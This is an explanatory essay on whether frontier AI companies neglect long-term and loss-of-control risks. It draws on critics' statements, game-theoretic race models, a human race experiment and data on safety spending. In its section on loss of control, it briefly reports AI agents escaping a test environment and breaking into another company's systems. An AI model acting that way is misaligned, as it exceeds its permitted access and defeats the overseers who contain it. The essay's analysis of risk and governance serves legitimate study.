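# Do AI companies give too little weight to long-term risks? The argument, the evidence and the effects of saying so

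## What the claim says and what it assumes

Critics of the AI industry often claim that competition leads its biggest companies to neglect the most serious and lasting dangers of what they build. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, told Fortune in August 2025 that for the owners of the companies "what's driving the research is short-term profits". The magazine ran the interview again in March 2026, in Rogelberg's *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame* (2026). The claim mainly concerns frontier developers, or AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

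In that interview Hinton described inattention more than bad faith. He said researchers follow their curiosity about problems such as image recognition and do not start from a view of humanity's future. By November 2026 he was harsher, telling The Guardian that Altman of OpenAI, Zuckerberg of Meta and Musk of xAI "understand the risks" but would "rather have the money". NDTV Profit's *'Godfather Of AI' Accuses Altman, Musk And Zuckerberg Of Ignoring Risks* gives the remarks at length, and International Business Times' *A Pioneer In AI is Wondering Whether Humanity Might Be Better Off* (2026) reported the same charge on 4 November. Hinton presented this as his belief about their motives. Altman had said in September that the world should trust OpenAI because it understands the magnitude of its responsibilities.

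Columnists have relied more on the people who leave. John Thornhill, in The Straits Times' *Going faster will only slow AI down* (2026), cited a series of former Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees who say the companies do not take safety seriously enough. Early in 2026, City AM's *Should we be worried that AI’s referees are leaving the pitch?* described safety researchers working in organisations "running at breakneck speed". Jacob Coxon's departure in September drew the most attention. He had spent three years on research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and when he resigned he accused both of "gambling with our lives".

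People who resign in protest are not a fair sample of a company's staff, and City AM itself noted that ethics was not always the only reason they gave. Coxon's case is stronger than most because he left before his stock options vested, as Kim points out in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*, and because two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly backed parts of his account. This is good evidence that he is sincere, but weaker evidence that he has judged the danger correctly.

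"Short-term profits" and "gambling with our lives" are also two framings of the same complaint. Framing means presenting an issue so that some of its features stand out, which can change how an audience judges it. Hinton's phrase emphasizes greed, while Coxon's emphasizes the danger to everyone else. The argument can be made without either phrase, but "long-term" and "too little weight" need clearer definitions.

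### Three meanings of "long-term"

"Long-term" can mean distant in time. In an open letter of October 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, recalled that he used to tell himself catastrophic risks, if real, were "a remote problem" that others would solve in time.

"Long-term" can also describe a risk whose effects last, however soon the harm begins. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, sort risks by severity on roughly this basis. They call a risk catastrophic if it would affect about a tenth of the world's population or more but allow eventual recovery, and existential if it would cause human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The difference matters for policy because nobody can learn from an existential disaster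 and do better next time.

Finally, "long-term risks" often refers to one class of danger, loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their intentions. Nolan (2025) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said nearly half of the staff who once worked on the "long-term risks of superpowerful AI" had left. Here the phrase described a field of work and implied no date. Hinton similarly distinguishes bad actors who misuse AI from AI that itself becomes a bad actor.

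Whether the claim applies to a company depends on what "long-term" means. Suppose a company's leaders expect superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task, within two years, but assign only a handful of staff to prepare for it. If "long-term" means distant, the claim does not apply, because the event is only two years away. Short-sightedness would not explain the company's conduct either, since a firm that builds data centres to earn money over many years is already planning beyond that date. If "long-term" means lasting, the claim applies in full, provided that a failure could not be undone. If it means loss of control, the claim applies only where the missing preparation concerns control. A company that did excellent work on keeping its system obedient, but gave no thought to the permanent power an obedient superintelligence would give its owners,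 would be neglecting a lasting risk but not a loss-of-control risk.

It is more useful to define a long-term risk by how long the harm would last than by how far off it is. The term then covers any risk of lasting or irreversible harm from advanced AI, whether people expect it soon or decades from now. A definition based on distance would exclude the cases that worry the critics most. Coxon warned that some who work on AI expect a serious threat to humanity by the end of the decade, according to Mint's *Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon quits over AI safety*. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reported on lectures in November 2026 in which Hinton and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano spoke of a safety timeline of about three years.

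Loss of control only partly overlaps with this category. Grey and Segerie divide risks by cause into misuse by people, misalignment (AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend) and systemic risks, which arise as AI spreads through economies and governments. An engineered pandemic or a dictatorship that cannot be removed could do permanent damage even if every AI system involved obeyed its users. A loss of control can also be brief. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Hinton compared such incidents to the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, a recoverable accident that served as an early warning.

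Near-term harm is harm that deployed AI already causes or clearly will cause, such as fraud, discrimination or job loss. News coverage often conflates it with long-term risk. In February 2026, Scripps News asked in *AI safety shake-up* whether commercial pressure was starting to outweigh "long-term safety commitments". One of its two main examples was Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI over plans for advertising in ChatGPT. Her complaint was about manipulation and dependence among current users. It may be well founded, and it does show commercial pressure, but it is weak evidence of how OpenAI treats the risk of irreversible disaster.

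### Too little by what standard?

A company underweights a risk when it gives that risk less money, time or influence over decisions than a stated standard requires. Critics often omit the standard, even though a company can meet one standard and fail another.

The least demanding test holds a company to its own stated beliefs, and much of the evidence comes from the companies' own staff. In response to Coxon, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior staff are more concerned, and that companies keep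 building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Grey and Segerie reproduce grades from an outside assessment in summer 2025, in which the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, rated seven companies' preparedness against existential risk. Anthropic received the highest grade, a D, Google DeepMind received a D-minus and the other five received an F, although companies were claiming that they would reach human-level general AI within the decade.

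Still, this test is harder to fail than it looks. Hubinger gave a personal estimate, and Marks stated that he was not speaking for Anthropic. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". Read literally, that allows full speed for a while. A company may also believe that the danger is great and that its own presence at the frontier reduces it. Coxon attributed this view to Anthropic, writing that its staff understand the risks but expect no rival to act as responsibly as they would.

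Another way to judge the company is by what it would choose if its rivals faced the same limits. Altman told employees in September 2026 that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside other labs, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). The industry calls this pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier development, alone or by agreement, so that safety work can keep up. Pachocki later proposed one form of pacing, which Kaplan summarises on Anthropic's behalf in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Each lab would adopt common limits, based partly on how well its raw models compress text, and would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on 30 November and argued that only law could secure general compliance,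 according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

Such statements imply that the companies would act differently under common rules. They deserve some skepticism, because an offer to slow down if everyone else does commits a company to nothing until an agreement exists, and a leading firm might welcome rules that hold back its challengers. Critics call that regulatory capture, which happens when regulated firms shape the rules to their own advantage.

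The most demanding standard is what society should want, which cannot be inferred from anyone's behaviour. Bengio's letter includes the sentence "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable." Hinton's more permissive proposal would require companies to show, as drug makers do, that a product brings more benefit than harm before they release it. A model with large medical benefits and a one-in-a-million chance of causing disaster might pass Hinton's test but would fail Bengio's.

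### What underweighting is not

A company that has not noticed a risk may fall short of what society should want, but it is not acting against its own beliefs, and learning about the risk might be enough to change its conduct. Coxon was partly accusing OpenAI of this kind of ignorance when he said its staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". The company's leaders can no longer plausibly claim ignorance, because Altman wrote in 2023 that AI could "cause grievous harm to the world".

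A better defence is honest disagreement, since a developer whose leaders think the risk is tiny can spend little on it in good faith. Some critics hold that companies exaggerate these risks. One version of their view, the distraction hypothesis, is that talk of existential risk draws attention away from near-term harms. But Bengio says he played down the danger for years because he needed to believe in work he loved, which complicates any appeal to good faith. If commercial and professional incentives shape beliefs as well as budgets, a company's spending can match its leaders' beliefs because those incentives led them to underestimate the risk.

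A company may also be unable to slow down alone. In a race dynamic, each developer moves faster or more carelessly because it expects rivals to do so. A company that stopped might lose its position and see others build the same system a few months later, with little change in the danger to the world. Kim compares the situation to an arms race in which no one wants to be the first to ease up. The Irish Times lists several pressures on Anthropic and OpenAI: fear of antitrust action if they agree among themselves to pause, competitive Chinese models, and planned stock offerings. These pressures are not equally good excuses, because antitrust law may forbid an agreement, whereas a stock offering only makes delay expensive. A company can also act alone, as Anthropic did in November 2026 when, days after its shares began trading, it postponed the initial training of its next flagship model by at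 least six weeks.

### The argument in five premises

With these distinctions in place, the claim can take the form of an argument whose steps stand or fall separately.

1. Being ahead pays.
2. Work on long-term risks costs speed.
3. Much of the harm would fall on others.
4. So each developer does less about long-term risks than it would if the same limits bound all of them.
5. That amount is too little for the size of the risk.

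The rewards behind premise 1 may be financial or political. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to UA.News, and Thornhill quotes President Trump's post "Whoever wins AI, wins!" But large valuations show that investors pay for a company's prospects, which is not quite the same as paying for it to come first. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, doubts that spending billions on a race to the most capable models is the best sales pitch. "Short-term profits" is also a loose description, because the financial rewards are mostly future revenue and market value. City AM describes an industry still under pressure to make very costly experimental tools profitable.

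Premise 2 holds for only some safety work. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have argued that safety and capability do not inherently conflict, because more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time. Nolan adds that when a more powerful model does depart from those intentions, the consequences can be worse. Training a model to follow instructions also makes it easier to sell, but isolating it on separate computers, monitoring it, or waiting until researchers understand it does not. During its delay, Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from expanding its models' capabilities to compliance, safety, monitoring and safeguards, with more than 100 further employees to follow, which directly slows its work on capabilities.

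Economists call the harm described in premise 3 an externality because it falls on people other than those who decide on the action. Extinction would kill the executives too, but a firm with 5,000 employees contains fewer than one in a million of the people alive, so the company bears only a very small part of the harm, while its owners keep the profits from going faster. However, outsiders would also share the benefits of advanced AI, such as new medicines, so premise 3 alone cannot show that companies move too fast.

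The inference to premise 4 does not require greed. Grey and Segerie separate three amplifiers of risk that public criticism tends to merge: races, which create pressure to deploy before adequate testing; corporate indifference, in which firms accept known risks for profit; and coordination failures, which block joint action even when everyone agrees on the problem. In his remark of November 2026, Hinton accused executives of indifference. Coxon's account of Anthropic describes a race among people who take the danger seriously, and premise 4 could be true of them even if Hinton were wrong about every executive he named. Whether competition lowers safety effort depends on conditions specified in formal race models.

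Premise 5 does not follow from premise 4. Developers might do less than they would under common limits and still do enough. Even if they all slowed down together, they might do too little, because an agreement among companies need not count the interests of people outside them. Getting from premise 4 to premise 5 requires an estimate of the risk, and the available estimates measure different things. Hinton's 10% to 20% is the chance that AI wipes out humanity once superintelligence exists. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% covers the next decade. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, which Nolan cites, the typical respondent gave 5% for extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10% when the question specified loss of control. Premise 5 also depends on how much of the risk another month of delay or another hundred safety researchers would remove, which would remain unknown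 even if everyone agreed on the probability.

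## How competition can reduce safety effort

Economists studied the pattern behind premises 1 to 4 in patent races and polluting industries long before AI. They call it a collective action problem, in which every member of a group would do better if all cooperated, but each expects to gain by not cooperating, given what it thinks the others will do. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, applied the idea to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019).

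A company that is certain to be first still has ordinary reasons to make its product safe, because customers avoid dangerous products, courts award damages and regulators impose fines. If rivals appear and the largest reward goes to whoever finishes first, a company can improve its expected place in the race by moving money from safety testing to development. This worsens its rivals' expected places, which gives them a reason to do the same. If all the companies cut safety testing by similar amounts, their order hardly changes, but every system is riskier than it would have been.

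Askell and colleagues treat companies as pure profit-seekers only to analyse a bad case, and they say they do not find that picture plausible. Their argument does depend on premise 1, which they acknowledge may be false. Companies that enter a market late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some business scholars argue that this often outweighs the benefits of being first. AI development may also have no finishing line, in which case companies would compete to stay ahead. They would still be under pressure to hurry, especially when the gaps between them are small.

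Some collective action problems benefit the public. A price war hurts sellers, who would all prefer higher prices, but helps their customers. Cuts to safety are different because outsiders bear part of the risk. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles for a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians as well as drivers. They add that AI could also harm future generations, who cannot sue a company or take their business elsewhere.

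### A race between n teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents this reasoning as a mathematical model. The technical report became a journal article in 2016, and later race models build on it.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions lower it, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

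A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is large, the more capable team usually wins, so a team gains little by skipping precautions.

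Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the real position of AI researchers at the time, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. The task is to find an equilibrium, meaning a safety level that no team wants to leave while all the others keep to it. If one team lowers its level by a small amount ε, its prospects change as follows:

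- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, whatever the number of rivals.
- Winning is worth s to it, while losing to an equally careful rival is worth s(1 − e). Each extra win therefore gains it se.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it now runs ε more risk of disaster. This costs it ε/n.

The team stops cutting when the gain, ε·se/μ, equals the cost, ε/n. Cancelling ε and rearranging gives

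s = μ/(en),

with s = 1 whenever the formula gives more than 1. This matches the solution that Armstrong and colleagues report. The number of teams matters because of the cost. With more rivals, each team is less likely to win and so less likely to be the one whose lack of care causes the disaster, while the benefit of cutting stays the same.

With μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and five teams each choose 0.2. Halving enmity raises the level to 0.4 for five teams and to complete safety for two. A direct calculation confirms the two-team result at e = 1. At 0.5, each team wins half the time and succeeds in half of its wins, so its expected payoff is 0.25. If one team lowered its safety level to 0.4, it would win 59.5% of races, but its payoff would fall to 0.238. Raising the level to 0.6 would reduce its wins to 40.5% and its payoff to 0.243.

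The model also gives a clean test of premise 4. If a rule set one safety level for every team, lowering that level would no longer improve any team's chance of winning, so every team would want it set at 1, which is complete safety. This holds even for five hostile teams that would each choose 0.2 if they decided separately. The model does not include the public, so premise 4 can hold without premise 3. Harm to outsiders matters more for premise 5.

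The 80% chance of disaster for five hostile teams is not a forecast, because nobody has measured μ or e for the AI industry. Premise 2 is also built into the scoring rule, which subtracts a full unit of progress for every unit of safety. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) note in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* that companies in race models typically compete by sacrificing safety under a wide range of assumptions. But most of those models share the assumption that safety slows a company down, so their agreement is weaker support than it might seem.

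### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also found that more information makes the race more dangerous. Suppose every team can see the others' capabilities, and the leader has safety level s and is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The runner-up can win only by setting its own safety level more than Δ below s, so it would succeed with a probability of at most s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where 1 − e is the value it places on the leader's success relative to its own. The two are equal when s = Δ/e. If the leader sets s any higher, the runner-up gains by cutting safety to overtake it, so the highest safety level the leader can hold without being undercut falls as its lead narrows.

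The table applies the formulas to four races with μ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Safety level when nobody knows any capability | Chance of disaster when nobody knows | Chance of disaster when everyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 67% |

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risks and strong teams are more careful. At μ = 1 and e = 1, the overall danger is the same as when every team knows all the teams' capabilities. When skill matters more, adding teams can make such a race safer, because a weak team is then less likely to win.

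These results count against the hope that openness between labs will calm the race, but they assume that teams choose once and cannot react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a full stop to a maximum. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of institutions, rises at a fixed pace between those two speeds. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk does not fall as the firm moves further above the threshold.

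Whether the firms race depends on how dangerous racing is. They race when the risk is low. When the risk is high, mutual racing is no longer an equilibrium, and self-interested firms hold back without government intervention. At intermediate risk, both firms racing and both holding back are equilibria, so each firm does what it expects the other to do.

In a simplified case, racing at full speed makes both firms' profits grow by 4% a year, safety advances at half the full speed of development, and the yearly risk is constant above the threshold. The firms then earn more by pacing together than by racing together if the risk exceeds 2% a year, the growth they give up by slowing down. Below that level, premise 4 fails on the firms' own terms, because they would choose to race even under a common rule. Above it, they may still race if each expects the other to. Faster safety research makes pacing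 easier to sustain, but Fudenberg and Koh find that racing remains an equilibrium even when safety advances at close to the maximum speed of development.

In their model, secrecy does harm because a firm that can hide new capabilities for a time can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking a pacing arrangement more tempting. The earlier finding differs because it applies to a race that ends with one decisive move, where knowing a rival's position helps a team judge whether a gamble is worth taking. In a long race, the same knowledge lets a firm respond to a gamble before it succeeds. Frontier developers now release models months apart and respond to one another, which is closer to the long race. A sudden leap that put one company years ahead would make the race more like the decisive one, and for this reason Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress would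 weaken the incentive to cooperate.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know where the threshold is and how risk grows above it. Actual developers disagree about both. A firm that thinks the risk is 1% a year and a rival that thinks it is 10% would see themselves as playing different games.

### How much of the pressure comes from the prize

Several motives push a company to hurry, and they call for different remedies. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate them. In the model, three labs each devote a fixed 5% of their computing power to safety research and choose how to divide the rest between customers and capabilities research. The scenario runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future value of all three, while arriving earlier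 improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize.

Gan asks how large a reduction in danger a lab would require before it accepted one more month of delay. If a common rule delayed every lab equally, they would accept the month for a reduction of 0.25% in cumulative hazard, a running total of the risk. A lab in a race requires 8.3%, or 33 times as much. That figure has three parts:

- Discounting contributes 0.25 points, because money that arrives later is worth less.
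- Shared hazard contributes 0.50 points. A lab that slows down alone removes only its own third of the industry's danger but bears the whole cost of its delay.
- The contest contributes 7.5 points, because each month of delay hands better odds of the prize to rivals.

The requirement is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate of 0.25%, κ is how strongly an early arrival improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. Gan sets π at one half and κ at 0.075, which means that a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

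When the labs race, they devote half their computing power to capabilities, finish the period in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that maximises their joint value, the period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6%.

These sizes depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is a judgment rather than a measurement. Gan also chose κ so that the racing labs would spend exactly half their computing power on capabilities. The 7.5 points are therefore what the other two motives leave unexplained, if labs really do race that fast. The result still shows that discounting and shared hazard could not produce such a race in this model without a large prize for speed, but not how large the prize is in the real industry.

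The contest's share of the extra danger also depends on whether Gan removes the contest or the shared hazard first. Removing the contest first eliminates 91% of the gap between the 75% and the 6%. If the shared hazard goes first, the contest accounts for only 39%. The average is 65%. The order matters because the forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger is three times as responsive to the prize. When Gan lowers the assumed chance of catastrophe from 75% to 25%, the average falls to 44%. If the assumed chance is below about 12%, no value of κ makes labs choose the assumed speed. The decomposition therefore gives little guidance to people who think the risk is small.

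The number of competitors matters too. In Gan's main case, the required reduction is 5.0% a month with two labs, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts the total towards speed and raises the risk of doom once a firm achieves AGI (artificial general intelligence). The model also has a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

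Askell and colleagues explain that a firm may pursue something it expects to be worse than nothing because it expects a rival's version to be even worse. Coxon attributed much the same reasoning to his colleagues at Anthropic.

An obvious remedy is to have fewer developers. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve welfare in some circumstances. But a merger that slows the race also concentrates power, a lasting risk that these models do not include.

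### People in a simulated race

The models assume that companies calculate their best response. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed how people behaved in a simple race, where each participant played a company developing a technology against one competitor. They recruited 471 people online and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them, of whom 44% were South African and 11% Polish.

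In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. Against a Safe opponent, Unsafe earned 2.4 points and Safe earned 1; against an Unsafe opponent, they earned 2 and 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, and players who tied shared the prize. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback grew with the share of Unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

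Against an opponent who always played Safe, a player who also always played Safe would earn 59 points over nine rounds. Always playing Unsafe would earn an expected 109 points in the 10% group but only 12 in the 90% group. Even so, participants in the 90% group often chose Unsafe.

The results supported neither of the hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. Participants facing a maximum risk of 90% played Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%, with a difference of 0.03 standard deviations. Participants' appetite for risk, measured with a separate choice among gambles, did not predict their behaviour either. After seeing the early results, the researchers added a group facing a maximum risk of 10%. That group played Unsafe more often, by about a third of a standard deviation, but the lower risk may not be the only reason, because its members took part in a later wave.

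The main findings come from analyses that the researchers devised afterwards. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the opponent's previous move. When a player had just played Safe and was at an average position in the race, an Unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8 to 1.9. This resembles the chain of cuts in safety effort that Askell and colleagues describe.

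The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but the effect was statistically significant only in an analysis that accounted for the player's opening move. Among players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates show the opposite pattern, and those further ahead were slightly more likely to play Unsafe again. In the version of the analysis that the researchers had registered in advance, the effects of the opponent's move and of race position both narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

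The experiment also cannot show that competition reduces safety, because every participant had a competitor. Testing this would require a comparison group of people developing the same technology without a competitor. Opponents' moves were not random, so some of the apparent imitation may have other causes. Setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk, so the experiment leaves out the harm to others described in premise 3. The Future of Life Institute funded Han's work. The study is best read as modest evidence that people in a race copy each other's risk-taking, and weak evidence about executives, who have boards, lawyers and months to decide.

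### When competition leaves safety intact

Drug companies also gain by reaching the market first, yet they do not generally compete by skipping safety trials. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and market pressure make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause. With these pressures combined, even a race to the bottom would end at a level of safety most people accept.

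The model of Armstrong and colleagues does not include liability, but it is easy to add. If a team that causes a disaster loses an amount equal to the prize, and e = 1, then winning is worth s − (1 − s), or 2s − 1, and a small cut in safety lowers the team's expected payoff by 2ε/n instead of ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the loss, as before, gives s = 1/2 + μ/n. With μ = 1, five teams would choose a safety level of 0.7 instead of 0.2, even though they would be just as hostile and eager to win.

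Liability deters a company only if someone can collect damages from it. Askell and colleagues point out that the damage from an AI disaster could exceed what any company or insurer could pay, and that companies might then give too little weight to the worst outcomes. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to sue. A company that responds to liability will therefore take more care over a faulty product that injures a thousand people than over a small chance of killing everyone. This would explain why long-term risks might get too little weight even in a company that is careful about near-term harm.

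Some safety work also makes an AI system easier to sell, so it may slow a team down less than the models assume. Suppose that each unit of safety recovers a fraction b of the progress it takes away. A team that cuts its precautions then gains only 1 − b times as much progress, and the equilibrium safety level without information becomes s = μ/((1 − b)en). For five hostile teams, safety rises from 0.2 to 0.4 when b is 0.5, and is complete when b is 0.8.

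The value of b varies widely between precautions. Customers quickly notice a model that ignores instructions or invents facts, but they cannot tell whether its developer has ruled out a failure that would appear only in a far more powerful successor. Askell and colleagues compare the problem to aviation software, which passengers cannot inspect, and add that even developers may be unable to measure how safe a neural network is. Competition for customers can therefore improve the kinds of safety that show up in daily use without reducing long-term risks.

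Anthropic responds to the race models by arguing that a leading company can change these incentives for everyone, which it calls a "race to the top". In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Dario Amodei explained that a company that adopts a good safety practice improves its reputation with customers and recruits. Its rivals then copy the practice to avoid looking worse, and the pioneer must find another way to stand out. His example was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Anthropic funded this research before it had much commercial use, and other labs then took it up. In terms of the formula, the pioneer raises b for the whole industry. Anthropic also uses this argument to justify building frontier models at all, since rivals are more likely to copy a company they see as a serious competitor.

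Imitation of this kind is plausible when a practice is visible and requires fairly little sacrifice. Slowing down is harder to spread by example. When one of the three labs in Gan's model cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction expected if the rule bound all three labs.

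Gan's model supports the thesis more strongly on safety research. If every lab devoted 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 54%. But the labs would also respond to the lower danger by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, which would cancel part of the benefit. Even a successful race to the top could leave the labs moving faster than before. These figures carry the same caveats as Gan's other results. The model also leaves out customers who reward a lab for being careful, so it may understate how much one lab's example can influence the others.

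Reputation is central to the thesis, but other industries give reasons not to rely on it alone. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. The company had sold about 11 million of these cars worldwide over several years. Buyers had no way of noticing, and the pollution harmed everyone who breathed the air. Having a reputation to protect gave Volkswagen a reason to hide the problem as well as to avoid it.

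Boeing's case is harder to reconcile with the view that concern for reputation keeps companies careful, because the people at risk were passengers on its customers' aircraft. Under pressure from a new Airbus model, Boeing updated its 737 and tried to spare airlines the expense of retraining pilots in simulators. It left a new automatic flight-control feature out of the pilots' manuals. That feature contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing had a strong safety record to protect, risked large lawsuits and worked under a specialised regulator, but these incentives did not prevent the crashes.

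Both companies later paid billions of dollars, and aviation authorities grounded the 737 MAX until Boeing had fixed it. Penalties like these can lead an industry to improve, but only after failures that the industry and its customers survive.

The remaining way to keep competition from reducing safety effort is an agreement that companies can enforce. Askell and colleagues stress that companies can agree on a minimum level of care and still compete to build the better product. They expect cooperation to be easier when companies trust each other, when all of them have much to gain from success and much to lose from failure, and when a company that breaks the agreement gains little and does little damage to those that kept it.

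Gan is pessimistic about voluntary pledges to slow down, because any lab that keeps to the agreed pace can gain by speeding up again. But the labs in Gan's model set their research shares only once and cannot punish a lab that cheats. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other, and the threat of a return to racing can sustain an agreement if the risk is high enough and breaches are discovered soon enough. Whether a pledge can work without legal enforcement therefore depends on how quickly labs can detect that a rival has sped up its internal development.

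Gan also considers complete openness, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and in the model they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and their findings would also reach foreign competitors. The only catastrophe in Gan's model is a loss of control, so the model omits what malicious users might do with the published work.

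Competition law is another obstacle to any agreement. Gan reports that US Justice Department guidance calls for weighing the benefits and harms of qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting work case by case. Gan argues that a shared limit on the pace of research differs from an agreement on prices or output, but does not claim that exempting it from antitrust law would be harmless.

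## How much companies spend on long-term risks, and how much would be enough

Testing premise 5, that developers do too little given the size of the risk, requires an estimate of what they do now and a standard for what would be enough. Current effort is hard to estimate because AI companies do not report spending on long-term risks in a common form, and people can reasonably disagree about which work counts.

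Suppose a developer with a $1 billion research budget spends $20 million studying whether its models deceive the people who supervise them, and $180 million training models to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. The training makes the product easier to sell, and it may also make later systems easier to control. Safety takes 20% of the budget if the company counts this training as safety work, and 2% if it doesn't. No accounting rule determines which figure to report, so a company could announce a large safety budget made up entirely of work its customers would have paid for anyway.

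### Staff, computing power and publications

Counting safety staff raises the same classification problem. A headcount also doesn't show whether safety researchers get the equipment they need or whether executives act on their findings. It is most informative when it is close to zero. Outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

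Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger thezvi. It planned to add more than 100 people, about 2% of that number, to safety and compliance work during its November delay. That percentage shows the size of one shift in priorities but doesn't include the people who already worked on safety.

Computing power may be a better measure, because researchers inside a lab compete for it and executives have to decide who gets it. Outsiders rarely learn how it is divided. Gan, for example, assumed the 5% share for safety in the race model.

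OpenAI made the best-known promise in July 2023, when it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, to be used over four years, to a new "superalignment" team that would work out how to control superintelligence. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his group had at times struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had never given the team close to 20% of its computing power and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for it.

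OpenAI pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, so even if it had kept the pledge, the team's share of the total would have shrunk as the company added more. If OpenAI's computing power had then grown tenfold, the pledged amount would have been only 2% of the new total.

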